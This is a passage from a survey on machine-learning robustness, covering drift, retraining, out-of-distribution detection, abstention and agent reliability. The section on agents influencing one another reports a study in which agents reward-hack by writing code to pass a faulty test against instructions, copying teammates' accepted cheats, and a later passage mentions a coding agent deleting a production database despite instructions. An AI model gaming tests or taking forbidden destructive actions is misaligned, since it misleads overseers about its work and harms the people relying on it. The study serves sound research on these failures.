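In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) instead tried to prepare models for future data by averaging the parameters of past models or extending their trend. No method consistently beat simply using the latest model. They argue that without future data or strong assumptions about how the world changes, the future can differ from the past in any way.

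None of these experiments tested whether models that were more robust at release, for example to noisy images, decayed more slowly. There is little reason to expect a general link, since tolerating noisy images does not prepare a model for a new diagnostic code. A measure based on past drift is more promising. In Xiong's study, the methods whose most influential coefficients varied least from one training year to the next tended to age slowest. But that comparison covers only five methods, and the coefficients came from the same years as the tests. A developer with dated records can measure ageing more directly by training on data up to 2020, for example, and testing on each year since. This shows how robust the model is to the drift of those years, but future drift may be different.

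### Updating the model

Instead of relying on a model to withstand change, one can update it, most simply by retraining on a schedule. In Williams's study, half-yearly retraining reduced the average bed error from 7.42 to 4.02, and quarterly retraining reduced it to 4.48. The difference between the two schedules could be due to chance. Even with retraining, the error rose over the six years. Each round used all the earlier data, so recent changes had little weight. In the fraud study, retrained models also scored better than the fixed one, but their scores still declined.

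Updating can do harm when new labels are scarce. Ma and colleagues compared refitting their whole score with adjusting one number, the intercept $a$ in

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

Adjusting the intercept adds the same amount, $a$, to every patient's log-odds, so the ranking stays the same. In the medical test described earlier, where the base rate fell from 10% to 1%, the correct value is $a=-\ln 11\approx-2.4$. With 250 new labels, refitting lowered the typical AUROC by about 0.04, and adjusting the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. An intercept adjustment can correct for a changed base rate, but not for a change in what a symptom indicates.

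Retraining a model only when drift is detected can save effort. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compared daily retraining with retraining triggered by an entropy-based measure of drift. On simulated, financial and web-traffic data, triggered retraining performed nearly as well with far fewer updates (30 in the simulation, or 15% as many as daily retraining). On heart recordings it did much worse than daily retraining, because the relation between signals and labels had changed and the drift measure responded too weakly or too late.

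The response to a drift alarm has to suit the problem. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models of surgical outcomes from 2014 to 2023. Alarms led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. Recalibration stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, whereas the readmission model recovered both.

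*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats updating as a trade-off between steady reliability and the total cost of interventions. A simplified example shows how robustness affects this trade-off. Suppose each update costs $K$ and makes the model as good as new, after which the monthly cost of its extra errors grows steadily by $r$ every month. Updating every $T$ months then costs, per month,

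$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{rT}{2},$$

which is lowest at $T=\sqrt{2K/r}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2Kr}$. A model that ages a quarter as fast needs updates half as often and costs half as much to maintain. Robustness and adaptability therefore work together. The cost $K$ can be large, since Xiong and colleagues point out that clinical updates require expert labelling, computation and regulatory work.

### Continual learning and forgetting

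Retraining a large language model from scratch is expensive, so developers may continue training the existing one on new data, which is called continual learning. The main risk is forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities because the new training overwrites the parameters those abilities depend on.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 monthly collections of web text in order, from 2013 to 2024. Models updated only on new text became much worse at predicting old text. Replay, which mixes earlier data into each update, largely prevented this. With replay and a suitable learning schedule, a continually trained model nearly matched a series of models trained from scratch about every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation.

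The best amount of replay depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a mature programming library, but hurt on questions about PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. Old text about a fast-changing subject contains outdated answers, so remembering it can hurt performance.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models with web text newer than their original training data. Five of them got better at answering questions about later news, and average scores on 13 general tests changed by no more than 0.01. One reason for the mild forgetting is that 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier crawls, so the update included some replay of earlier data.

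Averages hid many changes in individual answers. On true-or-false questions about events before its original cutoff, the updated Llama-3.1-8B got 8.2% newly right and 8.5% newly wrong, a net change of −0.3 points. Some of these changes may reflect guessing rather than real learning or forgetting. But a company that had tested its product on the old model could still find that about one in twelve answers had gone from right to wrong.

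Systems can also adapt without changing their parameters, by storing notes from earlier sessions and reading them later. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) shows that agents with fixed parameters can still become less reliable as errors enter their stored memory, for example when they compress or revise it. Their replies may still look well formed as this happens.

### Detecting drift when labels are late or missing

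The surest way to detect a loss of accuracy is to compare a model's answers with correct labels, but labels may arrive late. The Veterans Health Administration waits 90 days to learn whether a risk score was right. Some labels never arrive, because nobody investigates the patients a model clears.

Monitoring the inputs requires no labels. Williams and colleagues used the population stability index, which sorts a feature's values into bins and compares the share in each bin at training time, $q_i$, with the share now, $p_i$:

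$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

They counted index values above 0.25 as a high degree of change. If the share of bedridden patients rose from 10% to 50%, as in the made-up drift requirement earlier, the index would be about 0.88. At the Australian hospital, the index for the patient's main complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter.

Checking one feature at a time can miss changes in how features combine, so Williams and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish the training years from later ones. Its AUROC was 0.701, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

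Input monitors detect changes in a model's inputs, not in its performance. They can raise an alarm when a shift is harmless, and they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, if two hospitals had identical images but different correct diagnoses, every input monitor would give the same readings at both. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that indirect monitoring may miss clinically relevant drift, while monitoring outcomes requires labels that may not be available.

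Monitoring the model's answers provides a little more information. For the test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the share of positive results is $q=0.90\pi+0.05(1-\pi)$, so

$$\pi=\frac{q-0.05}{0.85}.$$

If 13.5% of results are positive, the estimated base rate is 10%, and if 5.85% are positive, it is 1%. A hospital can therefore track label shift without labels, provided sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If they have, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, 13.5% of results would also be positive if only 1% of people were ill and a fault had raised the false alarm rate among healthy people from 5% to about 13%.

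Labeling a small random sample of new data can show whether a model's accuracy has fallen. If radiologists check 400 randomly chosen images each quarter and the model's accuracy is 94%, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so a fall to 90% would usually be noticeable. The sample has to include images that the model classified as normal, or the check won't find the cases it misses. Each hospital still largely decides for itself how much decline should trigger action. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found that experts widely recommend monitoring but that practical standards for thresholds and responses remain incomplete.

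### Drift that models cause

A model's predictions can change the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. If a high risk score leads a clinic to give a patient extra care, and the care keeps the patient out of hospital, the prediction will look like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records would give similar patients low risk scores, and the clinic might then stop giving them the extra care.

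Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of entering hospital without extra care, and the clinic gives more care when the predicted risk $p$ is higher, so the actual risk is $0.4-0.5p$. If the model predicts 40%, the extra care lowers the actual risk to 20%. A model retrained on that outcome predicts 20%, so the clinic gives less care and the risk rises to 30%. Further rounds of retraining give actual risks of 25% and 27.5%, and the predictions settle near 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome it produces.

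If the coefficient were 1.2 instead of 0.5, each retraining would overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues proved, under technical conditions on the loss, that repeated retraining converges if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. But a stable prediction does not necessarily lead to the best care. To find out what would happen without the extra care, the clinic would have to withhold it from some patients, which may be unethical.

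Generative models can change the data that future models train on, because people publish their output. In two of the three web collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, the estimated share of AI-generated text was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply. If each new model learned mainly from the output of the last, rare material could disappear. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 texts written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 texts mentions the disease, and a model trained only on those texts would then have no basis for mentioning it.

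Shumailov and colleagues described this progressive loss in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse. It depends on generated data replacing human data. In experiments published the same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when developers kept the original data and added generated data to it. Replay similarly keeps old web text in the training data.

A hospital can create a similar loop on a smaller scale. If radiologists approve reports drafted by the X-ray model, and the hospital later uses those reports as labels, any model mistakes they missed are labeled as correct in both the training and test sets. Measured accuracy can then rise while the number of wrong diagnoses stays the same. To avoid this, the hospital can keep a test set of recent images that radiologists have read without seeing the model's output.

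## Inputs and situations unlike the training data

Suppose developers trained the invented X-ray model on adult chests, and it receives an image of a child's chest, an adult image too blurred to read, and an image of a hand. All three are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind the training data did not represent, but good performance means something different for each. The child either has pneumonia or doesn't, so the model can still be right. The blurred image may no longer show whether the patient has pneumonia. Neither of the model's two answers is useful for the hand, so the best response is abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a person.

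Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the term semantic shift for inputs like the hand, which belong to none of the classes a model was built to recognise. Even a very accurate model cannot classify these inputs correctly. For the child and the blurred image, a developer can hope for correct answers, or at least accuracy that falls gradually as the inputs get stranger.

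### Losing accuracy gradually

Whether accuracy falls gradually depends on how one measures the strangeness of an input. Xu and colleagues found four groups of distortions on the scale of human difficulty described earlier, from ones that barely affected people's performance to an extreme group in which people were guessing. The image models they tested were usually more accurate than people on the easiest images. Once blurring had moved the images into the second-hardest group, people were often more accurate, so the models had lost accuracy faster.

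A gradual loss of accuracy gives users time to react. If accuracy falls from 94% to 92% and then 89% as a scanner wears out, a quarterly check of labelled images will probably reveal the trend, but if it drops from 94% to 55% in a week, many patients will get wrong answers before the next check. In extreme cases, where nobody can tell what the image shows, the model should abstain.

### What abstention costs

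Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Its developers then let it decline the 200 cases in which it is least confident, and these contain 68 of the errors. The model now makes 32 errors in 800 answers, so its error rate falls from 10% to 4%. The rate falls only because errors are more common in the declined cases than in the rest. Declining 200 cases at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the rate at about 10%.

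A radiologist has to read the 200 declined cases. The model would have got 132 of them right, so the radiologist does nearly two unnecessary readings for every error caught. At five minutes each, the readings take almost 17 hours. If the radiologist is wrong on 5% of them, the hospital ends up with 42 errors instead of 100. But the declined cases are probably harder than average for people too, and with a 20% error rate the total is 72. If no radiologist is available, only 768 of the 1,000 patients get a correct answer, compared with 900 when the model answered every case.

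Let the loss from a wrong answer be 1 and the loss from a second reading be $c$, and assume that the second reader is always right. Declining a case is worthwhile if the model's chance of being wrong on it is greater than $c$. The declined cases have an average error rate of 34%, so declining all of them is better than declining none if $c$ is below 0.34. The hospital might still do better by declining fewer, since the model may have only a 10% chance of error on the least doubtful of the 200. It should also check who is in the declined group, because a model could reach its 4% by declining nearly every child.

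*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a stricter kind of abstention that comes with a guarantee. The learner makes a prediction only where every rule of a chosen type that fits the training data perfectly gives the same answer. Suppose people have a disease when a blood value exceeds some unknown threshold, and in the training data the highest value among healthy people is 3 and the lowest among ill people is 5. The threshold could be anywhere between 3 and 5, so the learner predicts outside that range and abstains inside it.

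If the true rule is of the chosen type, every answer the learner gives is correct, whatever distribution the patients come from. A shift changes only how often the learner abstains, and if every new patient has a value of 4, it never answers. This guarantee is stronger than the smoothing certificates described earlier, which ensure that an answer won't change but not that it is right. But it fails under concept drift, because the old data no longer reflect the true rule. With large neural networks, the learner would rarely answer, because so many different networks fit the same training data that they would agree on very few new inputs.

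### How detectors score inputs

In practice, developers usually add an out-of-distribution detector to a model they have already trained. The detector gives each input a score $S(x)$, accepts the input if the score is at least some threshold $\lambda$, and otherwise flags it as unfamiliar. The simplest score is the model's highest output probability,

$$S(x)=\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x).$$

A model is not necessarily less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a yes-or-no model for pneumonia turns a total $z$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A typical pneumonia image with a total of 2 gets a probability of 88%. An image of a strange object with more of whatever the model measures might have a total of 6, which gives 99.8%.

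Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network computes in its later layers before it gives an answer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features $e(x)$ are from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$S(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features normally vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another 0.1, and the two are unrelated, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 25 for the second.

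Evaluators run a detector on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. AUROC here is the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input higher than a random unfamiliar one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on output probabilities and similar quantities had an average FPR95 of over 60% across 14 image models. If 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, a detector with an FPR95 of 60% misses 60 of them at that threshold. It flags the other 40 along with 495 familiar images, so only about 7% of the images it flags are unfamiliar.

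### Whether more accurate models detect better

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) tested the assumption, held by many researchers, that detection of unfamiliar images improves as a model becomes more accurate. The team used 56 versions of one image network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They combined each version with 21 detectors and tried them on eight sets of unfamiliar images, from species and objects outside ImageNet's categories to handwritten digits.

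Among models up to the standard version's 76.19% accuracy, more accurate ones were better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.082, which is so weak that it is safer to conclude that detection stopped improving than that it got worse. The positive correlation is also less general than it looks, because most of the models below the standard accuracy had been adversarially trained, which may itself affect detection. The study covers one architecture, though a smaller check on vision transformers gave similar results.

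One likely reason for the plateau is that some methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, also make the network's outputs less spread out. The outputs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs then overlap more, which most affects detectors that depend on the size of those outputs. The pairing of model and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, so the best detector for one model may be mediocre on another, even one with the same architecture.

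The study also shows that spotting errors and spotting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. The highest output probability separated right from wrong answers on familiar images with an AUROC of 0.85, but separated misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones with only 0.68. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 on the second task and 0.50, no better than chance, on the first. A hospital that wants its model to abstain both on difficult chest images and on images of hands may need two scores.

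### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no improvement of this kind can fix the underlying problem. A model trained to tell cars from trucks learns only what separates cars from trucks. If a dog shares some of the features that mark a truck, the model will classify it as a truck with high confidence, and nothing in its training discourages this. Its output probabilities show which known class fits best, and its features show whether an input is unusual in ways that mattered for the task, but neither shows whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

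In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether it could detect dogs as unfamiliar. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of just 0.537. Detectors also mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones. This happens with ImageNet photos that contain several objects, because more than one label fits and models are unsure about them. To find the limit of what features could do, the same researchers trained a classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not have the unfamiliar ones in advance. Even with the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set was more than five points short of perfect.

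They also reject the usual remedies. Measuring uncertainty about a model's parameters doesn't help in the long run, because that uncertainty disappears with enough familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs such as dogs can still appear. Training a model to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection on most test sets, but reduced accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under mild shifts.

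Modelling the familiar data directly can also fail, though it seems more principled. Suppose the familiar data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A very bad model, centred far below 0, ranks them from low to high, which gives 0.92. It does better because the unfamiliar data happen to lie above the familiar data, which can't be learned from the familiar data alone.

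Some poor results come from flaws in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class from the model's training data. Removing that class raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li's argument, since cleaning up a benchmark doesn't lead a car-and-truck classifier to learn about dogs.

A better reply is that a hospital mainly wants to avoid wrong answers, not to know where an image came from. If the model reads children's X-rays correctly, flagging them all wastes radiologists' time. Li and colleagues say that for mild shifts it is often better to answer well than to raise an alarm. Uncertainty helps a hospital avoid wrong answers wherever it tracks error, as it did on Krumpl's familiar images. Li and colleagues' objection remains strong for inputs on which the model is confident but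 none of its possible answers is right. A hospital can train a separate check for some of these inputs, because it knows which other body parts its scanners photograph. Li and colleagues found that an extra "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble what turns up later, so the check would probably catch hands but might miss something nobody had thought of.

### Instructions spread over several turns

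A language model's input is everything in its context, which may include the conversation so far, long documents, results from tools and messages from other agents. Almost every long context is new as a whole, even if each sentence in it is ordinary.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks that models could normally do, such as writing a short program or solving a school mathematics problem. The study split each instruction into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The splitting itself did little harm, since models kept 95% of their performance when they got all the pieces in one message.

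The researchers ran each task ten times to see whether the models had become less capable or less consistent. They called a model's 90th-percentile score on a task its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do the tasks on a good run, but their results varied much more from run to run. A common cause was that a model guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then stuck to it. Repeating all earlier information in every message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction.

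Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses in five models, ranging from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 scored highest with full instructions but did not have the smallest loss, so a single-message benchmark would not have identified the most robust model.

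The same team tested how much a model's earlier replies affect its last answer by replacing them with "Acknowledged" and having the model write that answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this fixed 51% of failed conversations but made 15% of successful ones fail. Tasks that required calling software functions benefited most, while programming tasks got worse, presumably because the deleted replies contained useful code. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing earlier replies recovered part of the lost performance, and it traced some failures to a detail the model had invented several turns before. Earlier replies can therefore mislead a model or give it useful information, so deleting all of them is too crude a remedy.

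Spreading a task over multiple turns can improve results. In *FronTalk* (2026), some models, including GPT-4o, built web pages better over several requests than when all the requests were in one prompt. Each request in *FronTalk* adds something to build, whereas the first messages in Laban's test leave out facts needed for the answer. Strong models can also be stable. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models still use earlier evidence correctly as a conversation changes. GPT-5 did so in all three conversation states for 76 of 100 cases, while most open models deteriorated far more.

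Evidence from real users is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' actual follow-up questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, but some of the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that scores still fell when models could search documents for information, and that the best search method for single questions had the largest drop.

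Early in such a conversation, the model doesn't yet have the information it needs, so a good response is to ask or wait. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) tested whether models abstained when a question was not yet answerable, and most scored only about 0.2 to 0.4. Training that rewarded both correct answers and abstention reduced the drop in multi-turn performance, which supports the idea that premature answers cause part of that drop.

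### Very long inputs

Models advertised as accepting a million tokens may still use such long inputs poorly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. It compared each model's average score on inputs up to 128,000 tokens with its average on inputs up to a million. The second average was 24.3% lower for a typical model, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Because the averages include shorter inputs, they understate the drop at a million tokens. However, some of the loss comes from missing text, because models that couldn't accept the longest inputs received them with the middle cut out.

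The loss in performance depended on the task. GPT-5.2 remained excellent at learning a task from examples in its input, scoring 98 over the full range, but its score for retrieving particular passages fell from 88 to 47. It dropped from fourth place to eighth.

Long inputs also make models less likely to abstain when they should. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents didn't mention. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 42% to 54%.

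Models may do worse on long inputs because longer texts usually contain more statements that resemble the answer, rather than because of length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) separated the two effects. With neutral filler, accuracy on a retrieval task stayed between 97% and 100% for four of five models. Adding a single statement that gave a different value for the item in question multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The tests used inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and included small models, so they don't rule out an effect of length at a million tokens. The results fit Lee's finding that lookalike text hurt performance more than a random document. If a company's files contain three versions of the same contract, removing the outdated ones may help more than shortening the input.

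### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent can also fail when its task hasn't changed, because a language model's output is partly random. If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. This matters to a company that uses an agent to process the same kind of refund every day.

The figure of 43% holds only if every task is equally hard. If task $i$ has a success rate $\rho_i$, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all $k$ runs is the average of $\rho_i^k$. For an agent that averages 90%, 43% is the lowest possible value over eight runs. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks. This agent is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

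Benchmarks often report a higher score, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives its expected value for one task as $1-(1-\rho_i)^k$, where $\rho_i$ is the agent's success rate on that task. With eight runs, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 99.6% on this measure, but 0.4% if all eight runs have to succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempts and keep one that works, but not a company whose agent sends refunds, because the company can't discard a failed attempt after the money has been sent.

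*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyses with several stages. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash was right in all three runs on 15 tasks (31.2%) and in at least one run on 26 (54.2%). It was right in only some runs on 11 tasks and in none on the other 22, so chance explains only some of its failures. On another group of 18 tasks it failed every time, which shows that a model can be consistent without being useful.

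Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency with $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds, 0.64 at a 90% success rate and 0 at 50%. An agent that always fails also scores 1, a perfect score like that of the constant X-ray model discussed earlier. They also test agents when tools time out or return their data in a different order. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

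### When other agents change an agent's conduct

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when some of that output is dishonest. Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

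When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which was also sensitive to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats shown, Luna's cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one, and GPT-4.1's rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

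This would look like progress to a developer who tracked only the share of submissions that passed, because the pass rate rises as cheating spreads. Here, the agent's conduct should stay stable. In the four-part definition, the target is the share of runs in which the agent keeps to the rules, the modifier is the record of teammates' work, and the domain might be records with up to three accepted cheats. By this standard, Luna was not robust in these tests, but Claude Opus 5.5 was, even though it passed none of the faulty ones.

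Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Agents may take acceptance as permission, or they may learn how to get past the test from a cheat left in the record. The results support both explanations, since agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted but also copied many rejected ones. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat from an honest agent cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Most agents cheated despite the warning once the record marked the cheat as accepted.

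Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. The ranking of models may also differ in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The effect was small when fresh agents took over with only written notes. Of these agents, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

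### Whether broad training makes unfamiliar situations rare

Unfamiliar inputs are arguably becoming less of a problem, because a model trained on much of the internet has seen children's X-rays, hands and dogs, and few inputs are truly unlike its training data. Some evidence supports this. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models with broader pretraining learn more features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and the newest language models lose somewhat less performance over several turns than those of 2025.

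The benefit of more training data depends on how the rare cases are distributed. Suppose that 1% of cases are rare, and that they consist of 10,000 kinds of situation, each with a chance of one in a million. After a million training examples, about 37% of these kinds are still missing from the data, but after ten million almost none are. If the same 1% instead consists of a million kinds, each with a chance of one in 100 million, going from one million to ten million examples reduces the missing share only from 99% to 90%. Li and colleagues give driving as an example of the second pattern, because strange events will always happen on the road but will be different each time.

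A model may handle a situation it has never seen by combining things it has learned. But familiar parts don't guarantee success. Models had trouble in Laban's test even though every message in it was an ordinary sentence. Broad training data cover the parts of such situations much better than the combinations.

Unfamiliar situations can account for most of the harm even if they become rare. Suppose a model makes ordinary mistakes in 4% of cases, each causing 1 unit of harm, and disastrous mistakes in 0.1% of cases, each causing 100 units. The disasters cause two and a half times as much harm as all the ordinary mistakes, though they barely affect accuracy. Tests can also easily miss them. If a model gets through 10,000 independent trials without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of failures out of their overall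 reliability score and treat it as a separate limit, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Which view is right depends on the use. For an assistant that drafts emails which people read before sending, average quality matters most, and broader training data improve it. Rare failures matter more for an agent with access to a company's systems. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. More training data might make such an event rarer, but a company can prevent it by not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

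## Whether robustness helps a model generalise

Developers can't foresee every unusual situation a model will meet, so it would be useful if robustness to the disturbances they can test also helped with the ones they can't. Researchers have often suggested that robust models generalise better, but the evidence is quite different depending on what "generalise" means. It can mean that a model does about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data, that it is easy to retrain for another task, or that it stays accurate under a distribution shift.

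### A theorem in favour

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved the result most favourable to the claim. They consider examples, each an input with its correct answer, and a loss that never exceeds $M$. In their sense, a learning algorithm is robust if someone can divide all possible examples into $K$ cells, before seeing the data, with the following property: whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the trained model's losses on them differ by at most $\epsilon$. With $n$ training examples, independently drawn, it then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

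$$\big|\text{true loss}-\text{training loss}\big|\le\epsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For example, $K=1{,}000$, $n=100{,}000$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ give a bound of $\epsilon+0.118$. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most $\epsilon$ plus 11.8 percentage points.

The proof compares the training set with the distribution cell by cell. If every cell held exactly its expected share of the training examples, replacing each new case with a training example from the same cell would change the average loss by at most $\epsilon$. In practice, chance puts too many training examples in some cells and too few in others. A cell that should hold 0.2% of the examples but holds 0.3% can distort the average loss by at most $0.001M$, and the square root in the formula limits the sum of these discrepancies. For the sum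 to be large, some group of cells must together hold far more than its share. That is very unlikely for any one group, but there are $2^K$ groups, and allowing for all of them produces the term $K\ln 2$.

The bound is useful only if $K$ is small compared with $n$. In the example, it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing once $K$ passes about 72,000. Suppose the losses stay close only in cells a tenth as wide as the range of each input. A model with three inputs then needs 1,000 cells for each possible answer, and a model with five needs 100,000, which is too many. An X-ray has many thousands of pixels, each of which is an input. Real X-rays fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so fewer cells might be enough, but it is hard to know how many are needed.

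A small gap between training and true loss also doesn't make a model good. The constant "no pneumonia" model described earlier needs only two cells, one for patients with pneumonia and one for everybody else, because its loss is the same throughout each. With $K=2$ and $\epsilon=0$ the bound is about 0.009, so the model's error on new patients will almost certainly be within one percentage point of its training error, but it will still miss every case of pneumonia.

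Xu and Mannor also proved that a weaker form of robustness is equivalent to generalising. An algorithm is weakly robust if, as the training set grows, the average loss on nearly all fresh test sets of the same size exceeds the training loss by at most an amount that shrinks to zero. They conclude that robustness is essential for learning to work. Unlike the stronger form, however, weak robustness does not require examples in the same cell to have similar losses, so it is close to a restatement of generalisation. A model can be weakly robust and still fail whenever an attacker changes the input slightly.

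Both results apply to new data from the same distribution as the training data. Xu and Mannor extend the theorem to examples that depend on one another, such as successive positions of a robot, but the new data still come from the same process. Their proof also indicates how a shift would affect the bound. The condition on losses covers every possible example in a cell, so a shift that only moves cases within their cells adds nothing to the bound. If a shift moves a tenth of patients from some cells to others, the shares of the cells change by 0.2 in total, and the bound in the example rises from $\epsilon+0.118$ to $\epsilon+0.318$. (A changed diagnosis also moves a case to another cell, since the cells divide up answers as well as inputs.) The extra term plays much the same role as the divergence in Ben-David's bound. A model that tolerates bigger changes can have bigger cells, and fewer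 shifts will move cases out of them. The theory therefore supports robustness as a protection against shifts that are small compared with the changes the model tolerates.

### When robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no model can be both highly accurate and robust. Robust accuracy here is the share of inputs a model gets right when an attacker may change each feature by up to a fixed amount. The right answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

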